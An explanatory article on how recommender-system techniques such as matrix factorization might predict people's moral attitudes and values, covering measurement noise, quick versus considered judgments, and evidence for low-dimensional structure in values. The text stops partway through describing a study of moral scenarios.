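# What recommender systems teach about predicting people's moral and personal values

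## How a recommender system predicts ratings nobody has given

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a person will like something they have not yet tried, so that a shop, streaming service or news feed can choose what to show them. Most such systems keep a record of what many people liked and use patterns in it to estimate the missing ratings. The same method can be applied to moral, political or personal questions to predict how someone would answer a question they have never faced, though the prediction may not be accurate. Recommender researchers have spent some thirty years studying how predictions of taste go wrong, and their findings can help identify similar problems in predicting values.

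### The table and its empty cells

A recommender system starts with a response matrix, a table with one row per person and one column per item, where each cell holds that person's response to that item. Nearly all the cells are empty. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix released a table of 480,189 customers by 17,770 films. Of its roughly 8.5 billion cells, only 100,480,507 held a rating, and the other 98.8 percent were blank (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). The ratings were also spread unevenly across customers and films. The average customer had rated 209 films, but many had rated fewer than five, and five people had rated more than 10,000 each. Almost half of all customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings.

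A table of people's answers to moral questions would also be mostly empty. Nobody has time to answer five thousand questions about right and wrong, so each person's row would hold only a few dozen answers.

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's response to an item from the responses of other people who answered other items similarly. The main alternative, content filtering, relies on recorded descriptions, such as that a film is a comedy and that a customer likes comedies. Because collaborative filtering needs no descriptions, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) calls it domain free, and it can be tried on values too. However, when a person or an item is new, it has no responses to predict from (the cold start problem).

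The older way to fill a cell is to look for neighbors. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) gives an example with four readers of Usenet, the discussion boards of the early internet, who scored articles from 1 to 5. To predict Ken's score for a new article, the system correlates his past scores with each other reader's, using only articles that both have scored. Ken's scores correlate perfectly with Meg's (+1), not at all with Nan's (0) and negatively with Lee's. The system then takes the other readers' scores for the new article, measures each one from that reader's own average, and combines them using the correlations as weights. Meg liked the article and Lee, who tends to disagree with Ken, did not, so both scores raise Ken's prediction. The method can also compare items instead of people. It can predict a person's rating of *Saving Private Ryan* from their ratings of films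 that tend to get similar ratings. In a table of moral questions, it might use a person's answers about abortion to predict their answer about assisted dying.

Two people can be compared as neighbors, though, only if they have answered some of the same questions. If each has answered thirty questions picked at random from five thousand, they will usually have none in common, so their answers can't be correlated.

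### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization gets around this by placing every person and every item on the same short list of dimensions. It approximates the big response matrix by multiplying a small table of person factors by a small table of item factors. Each dimension is a latent factor, "latent" because the fitting procedure infers it from patterns of response and nobody defines it beforehand. The number of factors is the rank of the model; Koren and colleagues give 20 to 100 as typical for films. Their full formula also has three simpler terms:

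predicted response = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the mean of all recorded responses. The person offset bᵤ is how far person *u*'s responses tend to be above or below that mean, and the item offset bᵢ is the same measure for item *i*. Only the last term matches a particular person to a particular item. In it, pᵤ is the person's list of factors, qᵢ is the item's list, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007), Funk, the programmer who popularized the method, explains it using action films. He multiplies how much action a film has by how much the person likes action, does the same for each of the other attributes, and adds the results.

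Now suppose the item is a moral question: how acceptable is it for a doctor to help a dying patient end their life, from 1 (never) to 5 (always)? Let the mean be 3.4, the person offset −0.2, the question offset 0.5, the person's two factors 0.8 and −0.3, and the question's two factors 1.0 and 0.5. Then:

3.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 + (0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.3 × 0.5) = 4.35

The 3.4 is the average answer across all people and all practices on the list. The −0.2 means that this person is a little stricter than most, or perhaps avoids the top of the scale; the number would be the same either way. The 0.5 means that people in general find assisted dying more acceptable than the average practice on the list. These add up to 3.7, and only the −0.2 is specific to this person. The two factors supply the rest of the prediction. An analyst who saw which questions score high on the first factor might decide that it concerns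 personal choice. This person leans that way (0.8) and the question depends heavily on it (1.0), so the prediction rises by 0.8. The second factor, which might be something like deference to critics of medical tradition or might have no sensible name, lowers the prediction by 0.15.

A high person offset can mean something different for moral answers than for star ratings. Five stars always means that the person liked the film, so a high offset indicates a generous rater. But the view that agreement expresses depends on the statement. If half the statements on a survey lean left and half lean right, a high offset indicates someone who tends to agree with any statement, which is a habit of answering rather than a moral view. The scale in the example avoids this problem because every question asks how acceptable something is.

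Where do the numbers come from? The fitting procedure looks for the offsets and factors that make this total as small as possible:

sum over recorded cells of (response − μ − bᵤ − bᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all offsets and factors)

The first part is the squared error on the known answers. The second part is a penalty on large numbers, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model would mostly memorize the known answers. At rank 50, the Netflix table needs about 25 million factor values, and a customer with four ratings has fifty factors. Infinitely many settings of those factors would fit the four ratings perfectly, and most would predict a fifth badly. The penalty keeps factors near zero until there is enough evidence to move them, so the prediction for someone with few answers stays close to the mean plus the item offset. Analysts usually choose λ by holding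 back some known answers and checking which value predicts them best.

Funk's method fits the factors by going through the recorded cells one at a time. Say the person in the example actually answers 5, when the prediction was 4.35, so the error is 0.65. The method moves each of the person's factors by a small fraction of the error times the question's matching factor, and also pulls it slightly toward zero. With a step size of 0.1 and a pull of 0.02, the person's factors go from 0.8 and −0.3 to about 0.863 and −0.267, which raises the prediction to 4.43. The method updates the question's factors in the same way, and loops through the whole table until the numbers settle. A second method, alternating least squares, holds all the item factors fixed while it solves for the person factors, then does the reverse. Because one set of factors is always fixed, each step is an ordinary regression.

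The factors a model learns are sometimes easy to interpret. In the Netflix data, Koren and colleagues found that the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious drama with strong female leads at the other. The second ranged from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. They also warn that some factors can't be interpreted at all.

### From Usenet to the Netflix Prize

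The term "collaborative filtering" comes from Tapestry, an early system in which readers at a single site could filter messages by other people's comments. Readers had to know whose opinions to trust. GroupLens calculated this from readers' ratings, which it shared between sites. MovieLens, a film recommendation site also used as a research platform, followed in 1997. People download its data hundreds of thousands of times a year, according to *The MovieLens Datasets* (Harper and Konstan, 2015).

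The Netflix Prize made the problem famous. On October 2, 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team to cut the error of the company's own system, Cinematch, by 10 percent. More than 50,000 contestants took part. Funk, a lone entrant whose real name is Brandyn Webb, published a factorization method early on. He had expected it only to match Cinematch, but it did much better, and other teams built on it. A merged team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in July 2009 with an improvement of 10.06 percent. A rival team submitted an entry twenty minutes later with the same score to four decimal places. The winners blended more than a hundred sets of predictions, most from variants of factorization.

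The large recommenders of 2025 and 2026 increasingly use transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes one at Netflix that learns to predict a viewer's next actions from 2 trillion tokens of past behavior. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model adapted to rank Netflix's catalog beat the existing ranker in a live test. Some of these recommenders still use the dot product. The feed code that X published in 2026 finds candidate posts by taking the dot product of a list of numbers for the user and a list for each post, and then a transformer ranks the results.

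A table of answers to moral questions is tiny compared with either company's logs. Factorization is still a sensible first model for it, partly because anyone can see which term produced which part of a prediction.

### Yardsticks, and what to compare them with

To test a method, researchers hide some known answers, predict them, and compare the predictions with the answers. Three measures recur in work on values. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer, in points on the scale. For example, the 4.35 predicted above, against an answer of 5, adds an error of 0.65 to that average. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are exactly right, and suits yes/no or multiple-choice questions. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to yes/no answers when the model gives each a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes"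 has a higher score than a randomly chosen "no", counting ties as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

The Netflix Prize scored predictions by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, so one large error raises the score more than several small ones. The scores Feuerverger and colleagues collected show why one such score means little by itself.

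| Prediction rule | Root mean squared error, in stars | Held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 1.1296 | probe set |
| Each person's own mean | 1.0688 | probe set |
| Each film's own mean | 1.0528 | probe set |
| Mean plus person and film offsets | 0.9841 | probe set |
| Cinematch | 0.9525 | test set |
| Funk's early entry | 0.8914 | quiz set |
| Winning entry, 2009 | 0.8567 | test set |

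The probe, quiz and test sets are random parts of one pool of recent ratings, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The winning entry's error is about 0.27 stars lower than that of the crudest rule. The two offsets, which don't match tastes to films, account for a little over half of that reduction. Thousands of people worked for three years on the rest, and the winner's squared error was still about 58 percent of the squared error from guessing the same number every time. Feuerverger and colleagues suspect that this was close to the limit for these data, because people rate inconsistently.

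Every score needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the average answer to the question. If 85 percent of people say that torturing a prisoner for fun is worse than stealing a car, a rule that always predicts "yes" is 85 percent accurate without using any information about the individual. A model that reaches 87 percent makes two fewer errors for every fifteen the rule makes. The right baseline depends on the metric. It is the question's mean for squared error, its median for absolute error, and its most common answer for accuracy.

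AUC often has this problem too, even though it appears immune. Suppose half the answers come from a question to which 90 percent of people say yes, and half from one to which 10 percent say yes. A rule that scores every cell by the question's average, ignoring who is answering, gets an AUC of 0.90 when the answers are pooled, but only 0.5 within either question. A high pooled AUC may therefore reflect only differences between questions, with no ability to predict how people differ. Averages over everyone can also hide bad predictions for people with unusual views. Such predictions are one of the harms of popularity bias, a system's tendency to favor what is common or widely liked.

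### From films to values

"Values" covers at least three things someone might want to predict. An attitude is a stance on an issue, such as support for a carbon tax. A moral judgment is a verdict on an act or a case, such as that a nurse was wrong to lie to a patient's family. A personal value is a lasting priority that guides many choices, such as putting security ahead of adventure when choosing a job, a town and a pension plan.

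Attitudes and moral judgments fit easily into the cells of a response matrix, but personal values fit less well. Researchers can ask people how much security matters to them and record a number, but a priority that guides many choices should affect responses in many cells. In the model, it looks more like a person factor than a response. Accurate predictions therefore don't necessarily show that a model has found people's values. For example, a model might predict someone's stance on a carbon tax from their party and other policy views without having found any priority that the person would recognize as their own.

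The answers in empty cells are missing at random if, given the recorded answers, the chance that an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Otherwise, they are missing not at random.

Film ratings are a clear example of the second, since people mostly watch films they expect to like. Resnick and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that if readers open only the articles a system recommends, their ratings are a biased sample for testing any other system. Their remedy was to ask everyone in the next trial to rate every article in a common set. Survey researchers can do the same with moral questions, at least with people willing to answer them all.

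Using a recommender system to predict people's values instead of their film ratings relies on four assumptions. All four are shaky for films too, but a wrong film prediction usually does little harm.

1. People's answers share structure. If agreement on ten questions says nothing about an eleventh, other people's rows are no help. Resnick and colleagues worried that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, and kept a separate table for each newsgroup. In the same way, two people who agree about taxes and immigration may part ways over eating meat.

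2. The recorded answers measure what one wants to predict. Someone who taps "acceptable" ten seconds after reading a question about selling kidneys might say the opposite after a week of thought and a talk with a donor. A model fitted to the taps will predict more taps, and it can do so very accurately.

3. The answers seen are a fair sample of those unseen. People who hold an unpopular view about, say, the age of consent may skip that question. The answers that remain will make the view look rarer than it is, and the model will then assign the common view to the people who skipped.

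4. Predicting does not change the answer. A forecast that someone will hate a film leaves the film as it was, though it may keep them from ever watching it. Tell an undecided person that people like them oppose assisted dying, and they may start to oppose it, in which case the prediction comes true partly because someone made it.

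## What an answer measures: noise, quick reactions and considered judgment

Whether recorded answers measure the right thing depends on what someone wants to know about the person, and there are at least four possibilities.

Suppose Dana is reading the news on her phone when she comes across a video of a man shouting at animal rights campaigners, and she watches it to the end. A survey then asks her whether the law should ban cages for laying hens. She has just paid more than usual for eggs, and she taps "no". If the survey had asked her on ten different days, she would have said "yes" on eight of them. But if she spent a month on the question, visited two farms and learned how often hens in crowded barns injure each other, she might decide that a ban would do the birds little good and settle on "no".

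A model could try to predict Dana's next click, her next stated answer, the stable attitude that leads her to say "yes" most days, or her considered judgment, which is the answer she would give after time, information and reflection. Her answer on Tuesday matches her considered judgment only by luck, because it was a reaction to the price of eggs. She may also have no stable attitude, because people sometimes come up with an answer only when someone asks.

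### Ratings change when people rate again

Suppose a person's rating of a film is the average they would give if they rated it over and over, plus a random error. The best possible predictor would predict the average exactly but could not predict the error. Its root mean squared error would therefore equal the standard deviation of the random errors, which is roughly their typical size. Recommender researchers call this lower limit on error the magic barrier. The corresponding upper limit on accuracy is called the noise ceiling.

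In *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, Bellogín, Said and de Vries trace the idea to an early film recommender that Hill and colleagues ran by email. Hill's team argued that the correlation between predictions and ratings can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two rounds of ratings by the same people. If the two rounds correlate at 0.81, for example, the limit is 0.9. The limit is above 0.81 because both rounds of ratings contain noise, while a perfect prediction would contain none.

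Bellogín and colleagues estimate the barrier from 6,299 new ratings by 306 users of the film site Moviepilot, all for films those users had already rated. Their estimate is the root mean squared difference between the old and new ratings, which is probably too high. If both ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, this difference is about 1.41 (√2) times the error of a predictor that knew the average rating each person would give each film.

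The correction matters for the Netflix Prize. When researchers asked people to rate the same films more than once, the root mean squared differences were about 0.56 to 0.82 stars. Dividing by 1.41 gives a barrier of roughly 0.39 to 0.58 stars, while the winning entry's error was 0.8567. Noise of that size would explain between a fifth and a little under half of the winner's squared error. The winner may therefore have been further from the limit than suspected, unless Netflix's own ratings were a good deal noisier. They could have been, since whole households often shared an account.

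The limit that noise places on prediction accuracy also differs from person to person. Bellogín and colleagues scored users by how much their ratings varied within categories such as genre, then split them into a steadier half and a more erratic half. On Moviepilot's scale of 0 to 100, a standard neighbor method had an error of 20.1 for the steadier half and 26.3 for the other. The score is crude, because someone who gives every film the same rating counts as perfectly steady, but it did correlate with how much people changed their ratings when asked again (up to 0.46 in absolute value). If values work the same way, an error that a better model could reduce for one person may be the lowest achievable for another.

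The barrier is itself an estimate, and *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) points out that earlier calculations ignored its uncertainty. Two systems with nearly equal scores could easily swap ranks if the same people rated the same films again.

### The same kidney question, twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether moral answers, like film ratings, change when people are asked again. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They saw 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, six of the pairs appeared twice per session, so a person could face the same choice twenty times. The software shuffled the order of the patients and of their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

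Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and three were hard. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours, had no elderly dependents, had waited 3 years and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 52.9 percent of the time.

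On the easy pairs, people nearly all agreed with each other and almost never changed their minds. On the hard pairs, people went against their own more frequent choice 12 to 14 percent of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people and simpler patient profiles, the rate for the three harder pairs was 5 to 10 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 percent for controversial pairs, which is higher than its tables support.)

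These rates make people look steadier than they are. Someone who answered the same question twenty times by flipping a coin would go against their own more common answer only about 41 percent of the time. A more useful figure is test-retest agreement, or how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The published averages and spreads imply that it was about 80 percent for the hard pairs. A model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right 86 to 88 percent of the time, which is the noise ceiling. A model that predicts 80 percent of such choices correctly is therefore about as accurate as asking the person once and assuming they will give the same answer again.

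Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. After each choice, a window let people confirm or change their answer, and they changed it in fewer than 2 percent of trials. Leaving out every answer that took under nine seconds did not make the rest more consistent. On the hard pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. For the pair described above, they took 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1.

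Close calls explain more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight they gave each feature, then added up the weights to get a total for each patient. On the hard pairs, people were more consistent when the two totals were further apart (rank correlation 0.54). Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick either without contradicting themselves, so some of the apparent instability may be indifference.

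But close calls are also the most informative questions. Everyone agrees on the easy pairs, so those answers reveal little about how people's priorities differ. Active learning, which picks each question for how much its answer should reveal, tends to choose close calls. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises researchers to consider how variable people's responses are before relying on active learning.

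In a second analysis, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session of each person's choices, then had the models predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each single-session model had about 60 choices to learn from, while the models compared across people had up to 600. Even for simulated respondents who always followed a fixed rule, single-session models of the same respondent agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. Limited data therefore probably accounts for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person, which was about 20 percent of pairs.

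The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and the analysis included only those who gave at least 300 answers. Doctors or patients might waver more or less than these volunteers did.

Asking someone the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces noise. If Dana answers ten times, we can learn that she usually says "yes" to a ban on cages. But if she would say "no" after a month of thought, averaging her quick answers won't reveal that, because the difference between them and her considered answer isn't random.

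### Predicting slow answers from quick ones

Considered answers take a long time to collect. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project web page from the research nonprofit Ought, gives the example of a judgment that takes five hours of research and yields a single data point. The project's idea was to collect many quick answers and a few slow ones, and to train a model on both to predict the slow ones.

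*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested this on two kinds of question. In Fermi comparisons, people used back-of-the-envelope estimates to judge statements such as "the weight of a blue whale in kg is less than 50,000", without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's claim was true, and could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability. For a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, then another 60 seconds to revise it, then another 180. For Politifact, the times were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A "slow" answer therefore took at most about four minutes for a Fermi question and eight for Politifact.

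The volunteers gave 18,577 Fermi answers and 7,974 Politifact answers, counting each revision. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer. Evans and colleagues then hid some of the slow answers and tried to predict them using three versions of the training data, which included either all of the remaining slow answers, about 10 percent of them, or about 3 percent. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

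| Method | Politifact, all | Politifact, 10% | Politifact, 3% | Fermi, all | Fermi, 10% | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural, with steady change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
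| Regression that ignores who answered | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

The regression pooled everyone's answers to a question, regardless of who gave them. It did as well as matrix factorization or slightly better in every column but the last, so collaborative filtering gained almost nothing from the differences between people, which it is designed to use. On Politifact, even the regression's error was only 10 percent lower than that of predicting "50 percent" every time. A rule that was given whether each claim was true, and predicted people's average answer to true or false claims accordingly, did better than all the methods that had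 to work from people's answers.

Hiding all but 3 percent of the slow answers raised the regression's error on Politifact only slightly, from 0.123 to 0.127. This is weak evidence that quick answers can replace most slow ones, because the two kinds of answer were too similar for a good test.

Evans and colleagues call their own dataset "problematic". Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They also couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good, which would mean the differences among those people were mostly noise. Each person gave only a handful of answers, too few for any method to find much.

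These results don't show that collaborative filtering would also fail for values. Everyone who estimates the weight of a whale is aiming at the same number, and people differ mainly in how close they get. Two people who have thought hard about assisted dying may still disagree because one puts more weight on personal choice, and person factors are meant to capture lasting differences like that. The results also don't show that quick moral answers are a good substitute for considered ones, because a few minutes of arithmetic is a poor model of a month spent thinking about hens. Evans and colleagues tried a more personal question, asking researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but they got too few answers to analyze.

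### What people click and what they say they want

Most recommender systems learn from behavior because it is much more plentiful than survey answers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even for a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

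In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The thoughtful self gets an average value *v* from each item in a feed, gives up *W* by not doing something else, and after each item still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one. The visit has two phases. The first lasts until the thoughtful self has had enough, and is worth *v* − *W* per item. In the second, the person keeps scrolling only because items keep hooking them, and loses *W* per item. On average:

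benefit to the thoughtful self = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self stays away altogether.

If *v* is 3, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.75 and nothing hooks the impulsive self (*p* = 0), the person views 4 items and gains 8. If the platform switches to more compulsive material and *p* rises to 0.8, the person views 8 items but gains only 4. At *p* = 8/9 they view 12 items and gain nothing, and if *p* goes any higher, they quit the platform. If the platform instead finds material that holds the thoughtful self's interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.875 while *p* stays at zero, the person views 8 items and gains 16. Both changes lengthen the visit from 4 items to 8, so the platform can't work out from visit length alone whether the person gained 4 or 16.

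Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, either it is more compulsive or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. As a remedy, they suggest surveying some users about their satisfaction and checking whether it rises or falls as visits get longer.

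The model shows that clicks can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do. To study this on a real platform, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The users then rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

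Overall, they liked the ranked tweets very slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked political tweets were also a good deal angrier (0.75 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. So for politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted, though not by a huge amount.

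Milli and colleagues tested ranking by stated wants by building a feed for each user from the roughly twenty tweets that user had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed had less hostility toward the user's own side and about as much toward the other side. The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

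Milli and colleagues had users answer "yes", "no" or "indifferent" for each of about twenty tweets in a row. These stated answers were probably fairly quick. They are closer to considered judgments than clicks are, but Dana could say that she wants fewer videos of people shouting even if she hasn't thought at all about what she should be reading.

### Is considered judgment the right target?

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of the thoughtful self. Few people would object to this assumption when the choice is whether to eat potato chips, but it is harder to make for moral questions.

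The best argument for considered judgment is that reflection removes mistakes. Dana's "no" on Tuesday depended on what she had just paid for eggs, and she would probably agree that this was a bad reason. People also misread questions, get facts wrong and forget things they care about. Participants in the study by Evans and colleagues became more accurate when they had more time. But that study had an answer key, and nobody has one for the ethics of cages, so we can't directly check whether Dana's month of thought improved her view or only changed it.

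Thinking longer may not always improve a judgment. It can make people better at defending what they already wanted to believe. A quick reaction can also be worth keeping. Someone who follows a clever argument to the conclusion that cruelty is fine may do well to trust their revulsion instead. Slower thinking also doesn't reliably make people more open to the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own side may be partly a deliberate preference, because users still favored it, perhaps more strongly, when they said what they wanted to see.

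A deeper objection is that reflection may have no unique end point. Suppose Dana visits the cage farm first, is horrified, reads everything afterwards with that in mind, and ends up in favor of the ban. If she had started with a family that struggles to afford eggs, she might have ended up against it, just as sincerely and after just as much thought. The philosopher John Rawls called the aim of such thinking "reflective equilibrium", a state in which a person's principles and their verdicts on particular cases fit together. But there may be several such states, and which one Dana reaches could depend on the order in which she hears things. In that case "Dana's considered judgment" doesn't refer to a single answer, and a prediction of it can't be right or wrong.

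One reply is to spell out the conditions, for example by asking what Dana would say after a week with a given briefing and an hour's talk with a farmer and a campaigner. That question has an answer, or at least a set of probabilities. But whoever writes the briefing has some influence over the result, and a different briefing might be just as defensible.

Another reply is to vary the conditions and see what stays the same. If Dana says "yes" whichever farm she visits first, the objection has no force for that question. If her answer depends on the order, an honest forecaster would report that and give a probability of "yes", such as 60 percent, instead of a single answer. People would probably condemn torturing a prisoner for fun under nearly all conditions, and their answers would probably vary mostly on contested questions, which are unfortunately the ones where a prediction would be most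 useful.

Reflection can also be useful without a single end point, because it can rule out some answers even when it can't choose among the rest. If Dana opposes the ban only because she mistakenly thinks it would outlaw eggs, she will drop that reason however she reflects, as long as she reads the bill.

These replies seem good enough to keep considered judgment as a target, provided that the prediction comes with a description of the conditions under which people would make that judgment. Anyone testing such a prediction will have to put at least some people through those conditions. Judging by the trouble Evans and colleagues had, the conditions will need to be much more demanding than a few extra minutes.

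## Whether values can be described by a few dimensions

Other people's answers help a forecaster predict someone's quick answers or considered judgments only if opinions on different questions are related. Matrix factorization relies on the low-rank assumption, which is that a few factors for each person and each question, together with the mean and the two offsets, account for nearly all of every response, and that the small remainder has no pattern. If this held for values with a rank of five, Dana's offset and five factors would determine most of her answers, and anyone with the same six numbers would agree with her about nearly everything, from hen cages and abortion to inheritance tax and lying to a dying patient.

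The assumption combines two claims. In *The Structure of Political Choices*, Marble and Tyler (2021) point out that either can be true without the other. One is about dimensionality, the number of factors that people share, and the other is about constraint, how far those factors determine people's answers. Marble and Tyler's example of weak constraint is a fiscal conservative who favors generous unemployment benefits, perhaps after being unemployed. A population of such people could share a single left–right dimension and still be hard to predict.

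### The same equation in exams and politics

Psychologists and political scientists were using nearly the same equation decades before the Netflix Prize. Item response theory is a family of models for scoring tests. Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*, write it as:

probability of a correct answer = σ(bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

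The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. With only the two offsets, the model is the Rasch model, in which a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Adding factors lets some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others. For survey questions, a "yes" takes the place of a correct answer.

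Political scientists use ideal-point models, which place politicians and policies on a line that usually runs from left to right. A politician's ideal point is the policy they would like best, and they tend to vote for whichever option is closer to it. This may not sound like multiplying factors, but Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, give a short derivation. Let θ be the ideal point, *y* the policy if a bill passes and *n* the policy if it fails. The bill's advantage for this politician is the squared distance to *n* minus the squared distance to *y*:

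(θ − *n*)² − (θ − *y*)² = (*n*² − *y*²) + 2(*y* − *n*)θ

The θ² terms cancel, which leaves an offset for the bill plus a bill factor times a person factor. For example, if a bill would move policy from 0 to 1, its advantage is 2θ − 1, so politicians above the midpoint of 0.5 tend to vote for it. Adding random noise of a suitable shape makes the model identical to a standard exam-scoring model.

### Evidence that values share dimensions

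Some of the best evidence for structure in personal values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who asked people in many countries how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. He grouped these values into ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The ten form a circle. People who prioritize one value tend to prioritize its neighbors and give low priority to the values opposite it. One axis of the circle contrasts openness to change with conservation (security, conformity, and tradition). The other contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement) with self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

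A perfect circle of this kind would be a rank-two model. If a person leans in direction *a* with strength *s*, and a value lies in direction *v*, the predicted priority is *s* cos(*a* − *v*). This equals (*s* cos *a*)(cos *v*) + (*s* sin *a*)(sin *v*), the sum of two products, each multiplying a person factor by a value factor. For someone who leans directly toward self-transcendence, the model predicts the highest priority for values at that end, the lowest for those opposite, and an average priority for those a quarter of the way around. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating first, the same person offset as before, because some people call everything important.

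Dana's position on the circle wouldn't be enough to predict her answers to particular questions. Two people who care a lot about security may disagree about gun control because one thinks guns make families safer and the other thinks the opposite. A model would also need to capture such factual beliefs, which may take many more dimensions to describe than priorities do.

Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory to describe what people's moral judgments rest on. They began with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then added liberty and split fairness into equality and proportionality. Tests of the five original foundations across countries have had mixed results. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) found five factors in answers to a short questionnaire from 30 societies, although the questions related to those factors differently in Western and non-Western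 societies. Iurino and Saucier (2020) found weak support for the five-factor structure when they tested a short questionnaire in 27 countries.

Even the more favorable result poses a problem for collaborative filtering. If a question about chastity mostly reflects sanctity in one country and respect for parents in another, a model that pools the two countries will describe the question with one list of factors, which may be wrong for both.

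In *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (2021), Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues asked 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries about five dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who broke the rules and whether younger patients should get ventilators first, and looked for structure in the answers. Two dimensions explained more of the variation than chance would, and a second study of 1,300 people in the US gave similar results. But dimensions can explain more than chance would and still fall far short of determining most of people's answers, and five questions are too few to show how many dimensions morality has.

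*How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data* (Over and Greenberg, 2025) describes a study by Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools for self-reflection. The researchers wrote 323 short scenarios about behavior that some people might consider immoral and listed 38 principles that might explain an objection, such as dishonesty or disrespect for authority. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored each scenario on each principle. A person settled the larger disagreements between the models, and a team then reviewed the scores and found that only the scores for impurity needed changes. Each of 359 participants in the US rated about 130 scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

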